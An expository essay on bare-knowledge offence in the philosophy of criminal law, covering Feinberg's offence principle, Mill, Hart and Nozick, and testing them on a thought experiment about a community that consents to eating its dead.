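# Bare-knowledge offence: would living apart end conflicts over how others live?

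## What it means to be offended by the bare knowledge of something

Bare-knowledge offence is the distress people feel at knowing that others do something repugnant to them, without having seen, heard or otherwise encountered it. For example, someone might read in a newspaper about a rite in a distant city they never expect to visit, and lose sleep over it. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1926–2004) discussed distress at "bare knowledge" in the 1980s, in his work on which kinds of conduct a state may punish, and concluded that such distress does not justify a ban.

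Feinberg's question was part of a long dispute about the limits of the criminal law. John Stuart Mill had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. *The Limits of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who smashes up his own property. On Mill's view, the state may not stop him in order to spare someone else the distaste of knowing about it. Feinberg sought to repair Mill's view while keeping its spirit in the four volumes of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–1990), each of which examines one reason people give for restricting liberty. He accepted harm to others and offence to others as good reasons, but rejected harm to oneself and the mere immorality of an act.

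Feinberg argued for these verdicts by "coherence", as the political scientist Stanley Brubaker explained in a 1986 review of the volume on offence. Feinberg tried to show readers that if they rejected a judgment, they would have to give up other convictions they were unwilling to lose, which is why his books contain so many stories. Mill, by contrast, had tried to derive his verdicts from a single theory, utilitarianism.

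### Harm, offence and immorality

According to Feinberg's harm principle, preventing harm to people other than the actor is always a good reason for a criminal law, as long as the law would work and no equally effective alternative would have fewer drawbacks. Feinberg defined harm as a setback to someone's interests caused by another person's wrongful act. An interest is anything in which a person has a stake, such as health or savings. A professional tennis player who loses a final suffers a setback, sometimes a terrible one, but she isn't harmed in Feinberg's sense because her opponent has done nothing wrong.

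Offence covers many states that people dislike. The passage reprinted by MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) mentions disgust, shocked sensibilities, shame, irritation and even boredom. Cohen-Almagor (2020) explains in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously* that Feinberg also used the word in a stricter sense, in which an offended person dislikes her state of mind, attributes it to someone else's wrongful conduct, and resents that person for it.

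Harm and offence differ mainly in what they leave behind. Someone with a broken arm can't do things she could do last week, whereas offended states pass, "leaving us as whole and undamaged as we were before". *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) uses this line of Feinberg's to mark the boundary. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, follows the legal philosopher Douglas Husak in pointing out that people can be harmed without noticing it but can't be offended without feeling offended. A thief who empties a forgotten savings account harms the owner even if she never finds out, but she can't be offended by the theft unless she learns of it.

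The boundary between offence and harm is not firm. In a 1973 book, Feinberg still classed offence as a trivial kind of harm. Distress that lasts for months and stops a person from working also seems to set back her interests, which would make it a harm. The difficult cases of bare-knowledge offence are those in which the distress is real and unwelcome but much less severe.

Mill's official position left no room for laws against offence. Feinberg added an offence principle, which holds that preventing serious offence to others is also a good reason for a criminal law, if the law is probably necessary and would probably be effective. Simpson traces the reasoning to the law of nuisance. A neighbour's constant drilling may damage nothing, but it limits a person's liberty by taking over her attention and keeping her from what she was doing. Feinberg thought that offensive conduct could do the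 same. He treated offence as only one consideration, and weighed its seriousness against the value of the conduct.

He most wanted to exclude legal moralism, the view that an act's immorality can justify banning it even if it harms and offends no one. In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg (1987) called the opposite position "liberalism": only harm or offence to other people can justify a criminal prohibition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his definition makes moralists look cruder than they are, and this criticism has some merit. The judge Patrick Devlin, the best-known moralist of the period, treated immorality as a reason to ban an act, but one that privacy or liberty could outweigh. He thought adultery was wrong but opposed making it a crime.

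Legal moralism still has support outside philosophy. *Harm and Offense Today* (2024) cites a 2017 decision in which a US federal appeals court found a self-evident public interest in "promoting traditional moral norms and public order". But the case concerned public nudity, so the court did not have to decide whether the same interest extends to conduct that nobody sees.

### The bus ride

Feinberg wanted to persuade readers that some harmless conduct is bad enough to forbid. He asked them to imagine riding a crowded bus to an important appointment while other passengers get on and do unpleasant things. His 31 stories fall into six groups: affronts to the senses; disgust and revulsion; shock to moral, religious or patriotic sensibilities; shame, embarrassment and anxiety; annoyance, boredom and frustration; and fear, resentment, humiliation and anger.

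In one of the milder stories, a man scratches his fingernails across a slate and refuses to stop. In another, two people hold a conversation so loud and dull that nobody near them can think. Other stories are hard to read, such as the one in which a group of mourners brings a coffin onto the bus, breaks it open and smashes the dead man's face with hammers. Brubaker expected the stories to convince most readers that the law may sometimes restrict conduct because it is offensive.

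In every story, though, the offended person is sitting a few feet from the conduct and cannot easily leave. The ride therefore supports limits on what people do in front of others, but it does not directly support banning the same conduct out of sight. A reader who would forbid the hammering on the bus still has to decide whether to forbid it in a private cellar.

### Profound offence

Feinberg found that nuisance was an inadequate model for some of these reactions, and he called those profound offence. Brubaker's review and the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023) describe several ways it differs from ordinary offence.

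Profound offence feels deeper than even a gross annoyance, and people experience it as an affront to their very being. Knowledge alone can cause it, so looking away does not bring relief as it would from an ugly shirt. It is also impersonal, in that the offended person does not regard herself as the victim and is upset about the breach of a standard, not her own discomfort. Finally, it depends on a prior moral judgment. A bus passenger thinks someone scratching a slate is behaving wrongly because the noise is horrible, whereas someone profoundly offended by the mutilation of a corpse is horrified because she already thinks the act is wrong.

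Feinberg's examples include cannibalism, bestiality and the desecration of religious icons, and he expected most people to share the reaction to these. A more awkward example is the principled vegetarian, who may be hurt as much by the mere presence of a meat eater in the community as by a blow to the face. Few meat eaters would accept a ban on eating meat for that reason, even though the vegetarian's distress has all the features just described.

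In real cases, offence rarely comes from bare knowledge alone. In 1977 an American Nazi party announced an assembly in Skokie, a Chicago suburb where hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived, and the courts allowed it. Cohen-Almagor argues that survivors who stayed at home, drew the curtains and blocked their ears would still have found it hard to accept that Nazism could pass so close by. They would have been distressed without seeing or hearing the assembly. But the party's leader had picked Skokie because of its survivors, so he was also sending them a message, which strangers who keep to themselves do not do.

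Free Speech Debate's *Prevent harm, allow offence?* describes offence as "belief-mediated distress", a term it takes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The term fits bare knowledge especially well. A passenger smells a stench whatever he believes, but distress at bare knowledge depends on a belief, which need not be true. A convincing rumour about a community that does not exist would hurt as much as an accurate report about a real one.

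Philosophers disagree about how impersonal offence can be. Emily McTernan, whose account appears in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended* (2024), treats taking offence as a response to a slight, in which someone ignores, mistakes or attacks one's standing. On that account it is hard to see how strangers could offend a person they have never thought about, although a believer might take their contempt for what she holds sacred as a slight to her. *Toward a Theory of Offense* is closer to Feinberg's view. It holds that to feel offended is to judge that someone has violated a norm one endorses, and that no victim is necessary. The disagreement matters to the question of distance because people can violate a norm even when there is nobody present to slight.

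### Five complaints

People who object to how others live often make several complaints at once, and the complaints call for different remedies.

The bus passenger complains of unwanted contact because he has to see, hear or smell the conduct. A complaint about advertisement is about how the conduct is publicised. Feinberg imagined a neon sign selling tickets to cannibalism, bestiality and incest, and he accepted that the law could act against such an obtrusive display. Material effects, such as disease, traffic or a fall in house prices, are the changes that conduct makes to other people's lives apart from how they feel about it.

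Distress at bare knowledge is what a person feels when they are upset just by knowing about something, without any contact with it or material effects from it. A moral objection is different because it doesn't require distress. People can calmly believe that an act is wrong and that somebody should prevent it, as many do about frauds they read about in the business pages. The objection that would remain without contact, material effects or distress can be called the moral residue.

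One case can test all five complaints. In a hypothetical community, adult members agree, while of sound mind, that the others may eat their bodies after death. The members die of natural causes, those who eat the bodies do so willingly, and careful preparation removes any risk of disease.

The consent matters because Feinberg believed that events after a person's death can harm her by defeating interests she had in life, but that an act does no wrongful harm to someone who fully consented to it. He made an exception for the widow who learns that scientists have smashed her late husband's face in an experiment, because her offence is personal as well as profound. So we should also assume that the close relatives of the dead all belong to the community and agree to the practice.

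*Fit for Consumption* (Shahiefisally, 2025) argues that "Pure Cannibalism", eating human flesh without murder or any other crime, is already legal in England and Singapore. No English statute makes cannibalism an offence in itself. When two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy, the judges in *Dudley and Stephens* (1884) dealt with the killing but not the eating. Singapore's penal code mentions devouring a corpse only where this hides the body or obstructs an investigation. The argument about England relies on statutes and judges not having addressed the question, so a court could still disagree. Shahiefisally rejects the offence principle, but finds that under Feinberg's version of it the law would have to allow eating human flesh in private and might forbid it in public.

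### The same meal at five distances

We can move the meal further and further from the person who objects to it. It starts in the next seat on the bus, then moves to a closed house in the same town, to another continent, and to a settlement around another star. Last, it takes place in a simulated world that runs on a computer and sends out no information. We assume that the inhabitants of this world are conscious and that their deaths are real.

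| Where the meal takes place | Unwanted contact | Advertisement | Material effects | Distress at bare knowledge | Moral objection without distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next seat on the bus | Present | Present | Possible | Present, mixed with contact | Present |
| Closed house, same town | Gone | Only if the household publicises it | Possible | Present; its weight disputed | Present; its weight disputed |
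| Another continent | Gone | Only by broadcast or print | Slight | Strength and weight disputed | Present; its weight disputed |
| Another star | Gone | Only by signal, years late | Almost none | Strength and weight disputed | Present; its weight disputed |
| Sealed simulated world | Gone | Gone | The computer's running costs | Depends on what outsiders already know | Present; its weight disputed |

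Objectors have no contact with a practice that stays behind someone else's front door. Advertisements for it can reach them anywhere a signal can travel, but a rule of silence would prevent that at any distance. Material effects shrink more gradually as the distance grows. Neighbours of the closed house may say that the town has changed, and it is debatable whether a change in the town's character is a material effect or whether the complaint is really a moral objection. Even the sealed world uses hardware and electricity that somebody else might have wanted.

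It is harder to say how distress depends on distance. A newspaper reader on another continent can know as much about the meal as the people next door. If the meal took place near the closest star beyond the Sun, the news would take more than four years to arrive, so the reader would be upset about a meal that had ended long before. Whether people feel as strongly at such distances is a question for psychology.

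Whether their distress should count is a separate question. Feinberg thought that a complaint of this kind amounts to legal moralism. For Simester and von Hirsch, conduct needs an audience to be offensive, so closing the house is enough to end the offence, whatever the neighbours feel. Someone who thinks all suffering matters, whatever its cause, will want to count the neighbours' distress and the distant reader's too.

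In the sealed world, whether outsiders are offended depends on what they knew before it was sealed. If they never learned of the custom, it doesn't distress them, because offence has to be felt. But if the founders announced their plans before cutting the connection, outsiders would go on believing that the custom was practised and being distressed by it, and they could never find out whether it had since died out.

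The moral objection appears in every row of the table. The people who eat and the people who agreed to it are doing the same thing in each place, so anyone who thought it wrong on the bus for reasons unrelated to the other passengers has no reason to change her mind when it happens elsewhere. Others deny that it was ever wrong, or that its wrongness could entitle anyone to interfere.

Communities that have tried to live apart on Earth have still had neighbours, and news of them has still got out. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at almost every task, might be able to build and police worlds that have no neighbours and exchange no news. Would this separation end conflicts over how others live, or would some moral objections remain however far apart people lived?

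## The argument that bare-knowledge distress gives no claim against anyone

Liberals in Mill's tradition hold that people who suffer because they know how others live have no claim to make those others stop, whether they live next door or around another star. People may disapprove, argue and stay away, but they may not use the law against them, so the matter would be settled without anyone having to move. Mill, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and Feinberg all defended this view, with different arguments.

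### Pork and purses

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a country whose Muslim majority forbids everyone to eat pork. He gives the majority a good case. Their religion also forbids wine, but they think drinking it merely wrong, whereas pork disgusts them as unclean. They sincerely believe that God abhors it. The ban would not even be religious persecution, Mill argues, since no religion requires anyone to eat pork. He concludes that the only tenable ground for condemning the ban is that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes and private concerns.

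Mill's British readers ate pork and would have agreed easily, so he turned to Catholic objections to Protestant practices. Most Spaniards thought any worship but Roman Catholic worship was grossly impious, and Spanish law allowed no other kind in public. People across southern Europe found married clergy indecent and disgusting. A Protestant who resented being the target of those feelings could not consistently turn his own disgust into law unless he accepted what Mill called "the logic of persecutors", that they may persecute others because they are right, and that others may not persecute them because those others are wrong.

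Mill also considered a bigot who, when accused of ignoring other people's religious feelings, retorts that they ignore his by persisting in their "abominable worship". Mill replied that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone offended that he holds it, just as there is none between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it.

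The comparison can look circular, because we side with the owner on the assumption that the purse is his, while the bigot denies that a man's worship is his own affair. But the worshipper's feeling and the bigot's also differ in what they are about. The worshipper can have what he wants whatever the bigot does in his own chapel, whereas the bigot can't have what he wants unless the worshipper stops. The bigot's preference is nosy, meaning that it is about what other people do within their own lives. This difference doesn't prove that nosy preferences should count for nothing.

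Mill allowed coercion to prevent harm, and distress seems harmful, so it is less clear how he could exclude such distress. *Mill on Liberty* (Ten, 1980) examines the main answers. Earlier readers thought Mill protected conduct that doesn't affect others. Robert Paul Wolff objected that this would leave only trivial acts free, since having a Catholic neighbour may hurt a devout Calvinist as much as a blow to the face. J. C. Rees suggested that Mill meant to protect people's interests, and that upsetting someone need not damage an interest. But Rees thought that interests depend partly on what a society recognises, so a majority could protect its distaste by recognising it as an interest.

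Ten's own solution is that Mill was classifying reasons for coercion rather than acts. Nearly everything people do affects someone, and the distress may be severe, but other people's dislike, disgust or moral disapproval is never by itself a relevant reason for coercion. If a drunkard lets his family go hungry, the state may punish him for neglecting them, but not for drinking. On this reading, the majority's outrage has no weight at all.

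Mill thought that any other rule would have no limit. His example was a temperance society that wanted to ban the sale of alcohol. Its secretary claimed a right to legislate whenever someone else's social act invaded his "social rights". Mill took this to mean that everyone has a right to everyone else's perfect behaviour, which would leave no freedom except perhaps that of holding opinions in secret. If bare knowledge is enough to create a grievance, people could object even to those opinions once they found out about them.

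Mill also thought that when majorities voted on how someone else should live his own life, they were as likely to be wrong as right and often considered only their own preferences. He thought they were more often right than wrong about conduct that affected them, because they were then judging their own interests.

Mill still allowed people distressed by how a man lived to avoid his company, warn their friends about him and tell him to his face that he was a fool. He applied the same rule to Mormon polygamy, which he deeply disapproved of, and suggested that its critics send missionaries.

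### What a veto would leave

Hart, Devlin's best-known opponent, argued that a law against this kind of distress would leave people free only to do "those things to which no one seriously objects". People don't need protection for conduct that everyone already accepts, and Hart concluded that a liberty limited to such conduct is "clearly nugatory", or worthless. Brubaker quotes both phrases in the review of *Offense to Others*.

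In a footnote to *On Liberty*, Mill recounts that the Parsees fled from Persia to western India, where Hindu rulers let them settle on condition that they ate no beef. Muslim conquerors later let them stay on condition that they ate no pork. By Mill's time they ate neither, although their religion forbade neither. Mill told the story to show how obedience becomes custom, but it also shows how prohibitions accumulate when each powerful group can forbid what disgusts it. If later rulers had been vegetarian, they could have banned all other meat on the same grounds.

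Hart's argument is decisive against a veto, that is, a right never to suffer such distress. It is less effective against someone who asks only that the distress count for something. That rule would reduce liberty without eliminating it, because a ban would need enough distress to outweigh what people lost by it. A few neighbours' dislike of someone's curtains would fall far short of that.

An opponent of bans can answer this more modest proposal by arguing that the distress a ban spares strangers is small compared with the suffering it causes. The course reader *HUL 360* (Burra, 2018) reprints a passage in which Hart argues that coercion itself makes people suffer, even those who never break the law but live in fear of it. He thought this especially true of laws on sexual morality. Few people feel a daily urge to steal or wound, but sexual impulses are a recurrent part of ordinary life, and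 suppressing them can damage a person's happiness and emotional balance.

Distress at bare knowledge can also count against a ban. Some people would be distressed to learn that the police were breaking down doors to stop a harmless private ritual. If the state must count the distress of those who hate the ritual, it must count this distress too.

### Feinberg's scales

Feinberg accepted that offence can justify a law, so he could not follow Mill in giving it no weight. He was uneasy about this from the start. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, an early chapter on the subject, he pointed out that people take genuine offence at advertisements and inane chatter, and that prejudice can make innocent activities repulsive to them. He therefore required at least that the conduct be likely to offend almost everybody, not just a passing majority.

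*Offense to Others* contains a more elaborate balancing test, which Brubaker sets out. The legislator weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness depends on the offence's magnitude, how easily people can avoid it, and whether they exposed themselves to it voluntarily. Reasonableness depends on how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, its value to society, whether he could do it in a less offensive way, the nature of the locality, and whether he acts out of spite or malice.

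Magnitude covers how intensely people feel the offence and how many feel it. Simester and von Hirsch add that Feinberg started from a general presumption in favour of liberty, so the balancing test can require a clear result before a ban is justified. But Feinberg did not ask whether people had good reasons to be offended. If nearly everyone would predictably take intense offence at conduct that had hardly any value, he thought a ban could be reasonable even if the offence was unreasonable.

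The community that eats its consenting dead is a good case for trying out the test. The table compares a meal eaten on the bus with one eaten in a closed house that the whole town knows about.

| Consideration | Next seat on the bus | Closed house, known to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Intense and nearly universal | Nearly universal; intensity uncertain |
| Avoidability | Passengers must get off | Nobody can escape what they already know |
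| Voluntary exposure | None | None, unless people went looking for details |
| Personal importance | High, if the rite matters to the members | The same |
| Social value | Little, apart from any religious meaning | The same |
| Less offensive alternatives | Eating at home | Only secrecy, which has already failed |
| Locality | A shared public space | A private home |
| Spite or malice | Suspected, given the choice of a bus | No sign of it |

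The bus case is easy to judge because the meal offends nearly everyone, passengers can't get away without missing their appointments, and the members could eat at home. The closed house is much harder, because two of the considerations that usually protect private conduct no longer protect it.

One of them is avoidability. A film in an adult cinema offends less seriously than the same film on a billboard, because people who dislike it can walk past the cinema without seeing it. A townswoman who knows about the closed house can't avoid it in this way, because she will still know about it if she takes another route to work or emigrates. In this respect she is worse off than the bus passenger, who can get off at the next stop.

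The other is whether alternatives are available. A legislator would normally tell people who cause offence to do the offending thing somewhere else, but nowhere the members could go would trouble her less. They could have kept quiet, and a new household still could, but the town already knows about them, and that can't be undone.

Applied mechanically, the test might support a ban on cannibalism. The practice revolts almost everyone, the offence is inescapable, and most people would see little social value in it. Brubaker noticed this apparent danger, because the word "profound" suggests that the offence should weigh heavily, and bare knowledge can reach everybody. Feinberg nevertheless concluded that the test would not authorise a ban in such cases.

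The harms of enforcement support his conclusion. Feinberg argued in the early chapter that the police can enforce laws against private immorality only occasionally and at random, which creates unfairness and opportunities for blackmail. To deter people from what they do behind locked doors, officials would need to be able to look behind any of them. He added this loss of privacy to the usual harms of coercion, such as anxiety and hypocrisy, and called the total "exorbitant".

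A ban meant to spare people distressing knowledge might also spread it. Police searches would uncover households that nobody had heard of, and the whole town would learn about them from the trials. Simpson argues that regulating offence in general can make people readier to take offence, and so increase the amount of it. If so, distress could increase in the years after a ban.

### The dilemma

Besides his argument from weighing, Feinberg argued that someone who wants to punish conduct that harms nobody and that nobody sees must either rely on the offence principle or make a "(tacit) appeal to the illiberal principle of legal moralism". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes the passage, from page 68 of the book.

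If the townswoman relies on the offence principle, she is asking for relief from an unpleasant state of mind, which the legislator must treat like any other. She has never seen or smelt the meal, and she can sometimes think about other things, but the members would lose a rite that may be central to how they live and mourn. Given a presumption in favour of liberty, her complaint looks weak.

She will probably reply that she objects to people eating the dead, not to her own discomfort. This is an honest description of profound offence, which is about a broken standard and not about the offended person. But it also means that she wants the meal stopped whether or not it upsets anyone, which is legal moralism and no longer an argument from distress.

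Suppose a doctor offers her a harmless drug that would make her forget about the house for good. If she takes it gladly, her complaint was about distress, and the town has solved the problem without banning anything. If she refuses because the members would go on eating their dead, relieving her distress was never her aim. Most people with a serious moral objection would presumably refuse, and some would find the offer insulting.

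She might try a middle way and say that her distress deserves special weight because it is the right response to something terrible, unlike a fussy person's irritation at an ugly shirt. Many people would find this natural, and Brubaker lists Feinberg's refusal to consider whether offence is reasonable among the judgments that readers may find startling. But a legislator who did consider it would first have to decide whether the meal was wrong. If he decided that it was wrong enough to ban, he would have the same reason to ban it in a town where nobody minded. The special weight comes from the moral judgment, so her argument still depends on moralism.

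The philosopher Richard Wollheim, whose argument Ten discusses, also argued that if distress caused by the belief that an act is wrong could help make the act wrong, enough people could make it wrong simply by believing strongly enough that it was. Wollheim thought this absurd and concluded that utilitarians should leave such distress out of the calculation. Ten was not convinced that they can, since the distress is painful whatever causes it.

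Feinberg also predicted that people's fervour would leak away "like air through a punctured inner tube" once they recognised that the act violated nobody's rights and so was not truly wrongful. This is the weakest part of his argument, because it changes the meaning of "wrongful". The townswoman thinks the meal is a desecration. She may never have supposed that it violated anyone's rights, in which case proof that every member consented would not answer her objection. The dilemma doesn't depend on this prediction, only on her complaint being about either her distress or the act.

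In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg describes a case in which knowledge can do real damage. John Doe tortures dogs to death in his rented room, and his landlady is so shocked when she finds out that she has to go to hospital. Doe is sorry to have harmed a human being, so he buys a 500-acre ranch and continues alone at the centre of it. Feinberg would still stop him, for the sake of the animals, and proposed extending the harm principle to cover their interest in not having pain cruelly or wantonly inflicted on them. The ranch case therefore doesn't support the idea that outsiders' feelings can justify a ban.

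The landlady's case is harder. If similar news about the closed house put someone in hospital, it would be odd to call the effect mere offence. Ten considers strict Sabbatarians who become physically ill because the law allows entertainment on Sundays. One could blame their unusual sensitivity, but the entertainment would still be a partial cause of the illness. He suggests trying to shield or toughen such people, and adds that where this fails, one person's illness may still be a lesser evil than banning everything that could cause it. Feinberg's definition of harm offers another answer, because it requires a wrongful act as well as a setback to interests. The members have set back the sick person's interests, but it is hard to say how they have wronged her.

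### The widow and the neon sign

Feinberg allowed two exceptions, the neon sign and the widow mentioned earlier, which have different implications. The sign advertises tickets at $5, meals at $25 and close relatives at half price. Passers-by can't help reading it, so their offence no longer comes from bare knowledge. The town can remedy that offence by taking down the sign and leaving the house alone.

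The widow is a true exception, because she did not see the experiment and suffers only from knowing about it. Feinberg nevertheless thought her offence could justify a ban. He must therefore hold that bare knowledge can sometimes give someone a claim, as long as the offence is also personal. Hers is personal because she has a special tie to this particular body, whereas a stranger who reads about the experiment is defending a general standard.

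It is hard to know who else has such a tie. The hypothetical community included all the close relatives of the dead to avoid this question. But suppose one member's brother left years ago and can't bear the thought of what the others will do to her body. His case is much like the widow's, although his sister agreed to the practice and her wishes about her own body should carry some weight against his grief. A people might feel the same about their ancestors' bones, or a believer about a saint's.

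If every sincere feeling of kinship counted, the exception would leave little of the rule, since some people might feel akin to all of humanity. It seems reasonable to require an existing relationship with a particular person or thing. The brother would meet that requirement, and so perhaps would the people whose ancestors' bones are at stake, but a newspaper reader who objects to cannibalism in general would not.

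### Does liberalism win only by definition?

Brubaker accepted that Feinberg's argument works for committed liberals but doubted that it would persuade anyone else. When an objector turns out to be relying on legal moralism, Feinberg replies that a liberal must reject such claims "by definition". But someone horrified by the mutilation of a corpse may well answer that this is a good reason not to be a liberal.

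The reply is hard to dismiss because Feinberg's own method lets readers keep the convictions they are least willing to give up. Many people are more certain that corpses deserve respect than that the state may never enforce morality. If they follow his method, they may reject that liberal principle rather than give up their horror at the mistreatment of corpses.

Brubaker is right about the dilemma. It shows that the objector is making a moralist's argument, which is useful because many people don't realise they are making one, but it doesn't show that moralism is mistaken. Feinberg had promised to defend the value of liberty in a later volume, and Brubaker conceded in 1986 that it was too early to press this wider doubt. Still, Feinberg could not rely on that conclusion before he had argued for it.

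Liberals have arguments that don't depend on a definition. Mill, in his Spanish example, asks moralists to imagine themselves in a minority, and Feinberg's point about locked doors applies to anyone who values privacy. Neither argument is conclusive, because a moralist may sincerely accept that the state should stop *him* if he is the one doing wrong, and might enforce the law only when a case came to light by accident. Slippery-slope arguments aren't conclusive either. Brubaker remarks that a power to forbid sex with corpses doesn't entail a power to regulate what married couples do in bed, and Feinberg himself found such arguments unconvincing.

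Brubaker's second objection concerns punishment. In an essay published before *Offense to Others*, Feinberg had argued that punishment differs from a tax or a licence fee because it expresses condemnation. Brubaker argued that deterrence and rehabilitation protect future victims, but any further hardship that only expresses disapproval seems to protect nobody. He suggested that its purpose is to relieve the distress people feel at knowing about a crime, such as a burglary they have only read about. If he is right, every state that punishes in the ordinary way already caters to bare-knowledge offence.

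A year after the review, Feinberg answered a closely related argument from Devlin, who had said that judges could not punish wicked offenders more severely unless the law was concerned with morality for its own sake. Feinberg separated an institution's purpose from the rules by which it operates. People play football for exercise and entertainment, not to make anyone virtuous, but referees still treat a deliberate foul more seriously than an accidental one. Similarly, criminal courts are a "moral machine" that stamps a stigma on people, and fairness requires the stigma to match the blame. Liberals can accept this and still use the courts only to prevent harm and offence.

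This answers most of Brubaker's objection. A burglar has wronged a householder before any newspaper reader hears about it, so the state would have grounds to punish him even if no reader cared. But in the case of the closed house, nobody except the distressed outsiders would complain. Feinberg's answer doesn't fully explain why a state that wanted only to prevent harm would need to stigmatise people, though he could say that fear of disgrace also deters.

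### A wrong as well as an affront

Brubaker thought Feinberg excluded too much, but Simester and von Hirsch worry that he includes too much. If offence is just an affront to people's sensibilities, and the reasons for it don't matter, a legislator could in principle ban anything that enough people disliked strongly enough.

Simester and von Hirsch give begging as an example. Beggars usually have few other ways to get money, and Feinberg's test counts this in their favour. But it is only one factor among several, and growing public irritation could outweigh it. This was a real concern in 2002, when they cited Mayor Rudolph Giuliani's campaign against begging in New York and harsh English measures of 1998 against noisy neighbours as signs of declining tolerance. They considered making a lack of alternatives an absolute bar to punishment, but decided against it because there might be only one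 way to do something both trivial and extremely offensive.

Simester and von Hirsch require a wrong as well as an affront. A man in a bright orange tie may annoy a stranger, but the stranger needs a further reason to accuse him of misconduct. He might have one at an Irish society's St Patrick's Day ball, where the colour could be an insult, or on a submarine, if the two were stuck together for three months and most of the crew hated orange. If the law did not require such a reason, they argue, it would enforce "aesthetic majoritarianism". It would also condemn people who had done nothing to deserve it, because punishment treats an offender as a wrongdoer.

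Feinberg said that offence involves a wrong, but he thought that anyone who puts another person in an offended state without justification or excuse wrongs them. Simester and von Hirsch reasonably complain that the requirement of a wrong then adds almost nothing. Feinberg's earlier rule that conduct must offend almost everybody protects beggars better, since many people feel sorry for them, but that protection would last only as long as the sympathy did.

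For bare-knowledge offence, the amendment supports the liberal conclusion better than Feinberg's test does. Simester and von Hirsch discuss two wrongs that could justify a law. One is insult, which treats people with contempt. The other is exhibitionism, which forces people into someone else's intimate life, as when a couple have sex on the grass beside a man trying to read his newspaper. The members of the closed house do neither, so the distress over what they do doesn't count towards justifying a law, and a legislator doesn't have to weigh a hundred thousand bad nights against one meal.

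But the amendment has to count only wrongs done to the offended person. Otherwise the townswoman could cite eating the dead as a wrong, and the amendment would bring back legal moralism, which Feinberg hoped to avoid by ignoring people's reasons. Victims of insult and exhibitionism meet this condition because, unlike the townswoman, they can say what the other person did to them.

### Distress as something good

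All these arguments treat distress as bad, even if the law should put up with it. Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, argues that Mill must have regarded moral distress as a positive good, not as a harm for society to prevent. According to Waldron, an analysis of the word "harm" can't settle whether the harm principle covers such distress, so we have to look at Mill's reasons for adopting the principle. Mill valued moral confrontation and the shattering of moral complacency because he thought they led to social progress.

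Waldron's view goes further than Ten's, which is that Mill gave the distress no weight either way. Waldron accepts that his interpretation would clash with a utilitarianism that cared only about pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but he denies that Mill's was so crude. *On Liberty* offers him some support. Mill wanted people to learn from one another's "experiments in living", and in the chapter that discusses pork he says they should press their views on each other, even when the advice is unwelcome.

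A woman who is upset by news of the closed house might ask herself, for the first time, why she thinks the dead should be buried and what the living owe to a body. She might keep her opinion and understand it better. But she might also become more certain that her own customs are the only decent ones. Distress can stop thought as well as provoke it, so Waldron's interpretation is more convincing as an explanation of why Mill would refuse to suppress distress in general than as a claim that every instance does some good.

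Whatever good the distress does probably depends on contact. People shocked by a headline can't learn from it how those who practise the rite would answer their objections, or what the rite means to them. If Waldron is right, Mill would have had a reason to regret a perfectly sealed world even if it ended everyone's distress, because the people outside would lose a chance to discover that they were mistaken. So would the people inside, since nobody could reach them to argue that they should stop.

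## Separate communities and worlds as the remedy

If the liberals are right, the townswoman has no claim against the closed house, but she still has to live near it. She passes it on her way to work, and the people inside vote in the same elections as she does. As a practical addition to the liberal argument, several writers have proposed that people who disagree about how to live should live in separate places under their own rules, with somebody to stop them from crossing each other's boundaries by force. Most conflicts over how others live should then end, because nobody would have to put up with anyone else's way of life.

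The proposals differ on who would guard the boundaries, how people would cross them, and what would happen to those who still minded what people did on the other side.

### A utopia made of utopias

The American philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known version of this remedy in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Earlier in the book he had defended a minimal state, which protects people's rights, enforces their contracts and does little else, and he wanted to show that such a state could be inspiring. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains that he began with how much people differ. He listed a few dozen people, including Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor and Picasso, along with the reader and the reader's parents, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for them all. He thought not, and concluded that the best society would have room for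 many kinds of community.

Nozick also reached this conclusion through a thought experiment, which Bader reconstructs in *The framework for utopia*. Suppose you could create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants have the same power, so any of them can leave for a better world they imagine. You may not specify that they all love your world. A world is stable when none of its members can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. A stable world is the best possible one for its members, as they see it, and because people differ, there will be many such worlds.

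In real life people would found, join and leave communities instead. The minimal state would keep the peace and make sure that nobody had to join or stay against their will. A community's rules could be much stricter than the state's. A kibbutz could require all its members to pool their income, and a religious community could restrict what its members read and whom they slept with.

Nozick considered bare knowledge when he asked why a small community may impose rules that a nation may not. Members of a small community can't avoid meeting one another, whereas citizens of a nation merely know that nonconformists exist somewhere. This knowledge may make them very unhappy, but Nozick denied that it harms them or violates their rights. A village that owned its land jointly could therefore forbid eating the dead on that land, but could not send anyone to stop the practice in the next valley.

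Nozick was less sure about public streets in a village without jointly owned land. He asked, without answering, whether a majority that may forbid nudity there because people can't help seeing it may also require everyone to wear a badge proving that they have given to the poor.

Nozick considered how people who care how others live would respond to his framework. Some utopians want their own kind of community to exist but don't need everyone to join it, and they can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries want everyone to join them willingly, so they can support it too. Imperialists would use force, and Nozick expected them to oppose the framework for as long as anybody disagreed with them.

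Some critics took this to mean that the framework outlaws imperialist communities. Bader replies that it outlaws only imperialist behaviour. Imperialists can live together under the rules they favour, and there may be no other community they would rather join, but they can't have a world in which everyone else obeys those rules too. Missionaries will also be disappointed if their neighbours do not convert.

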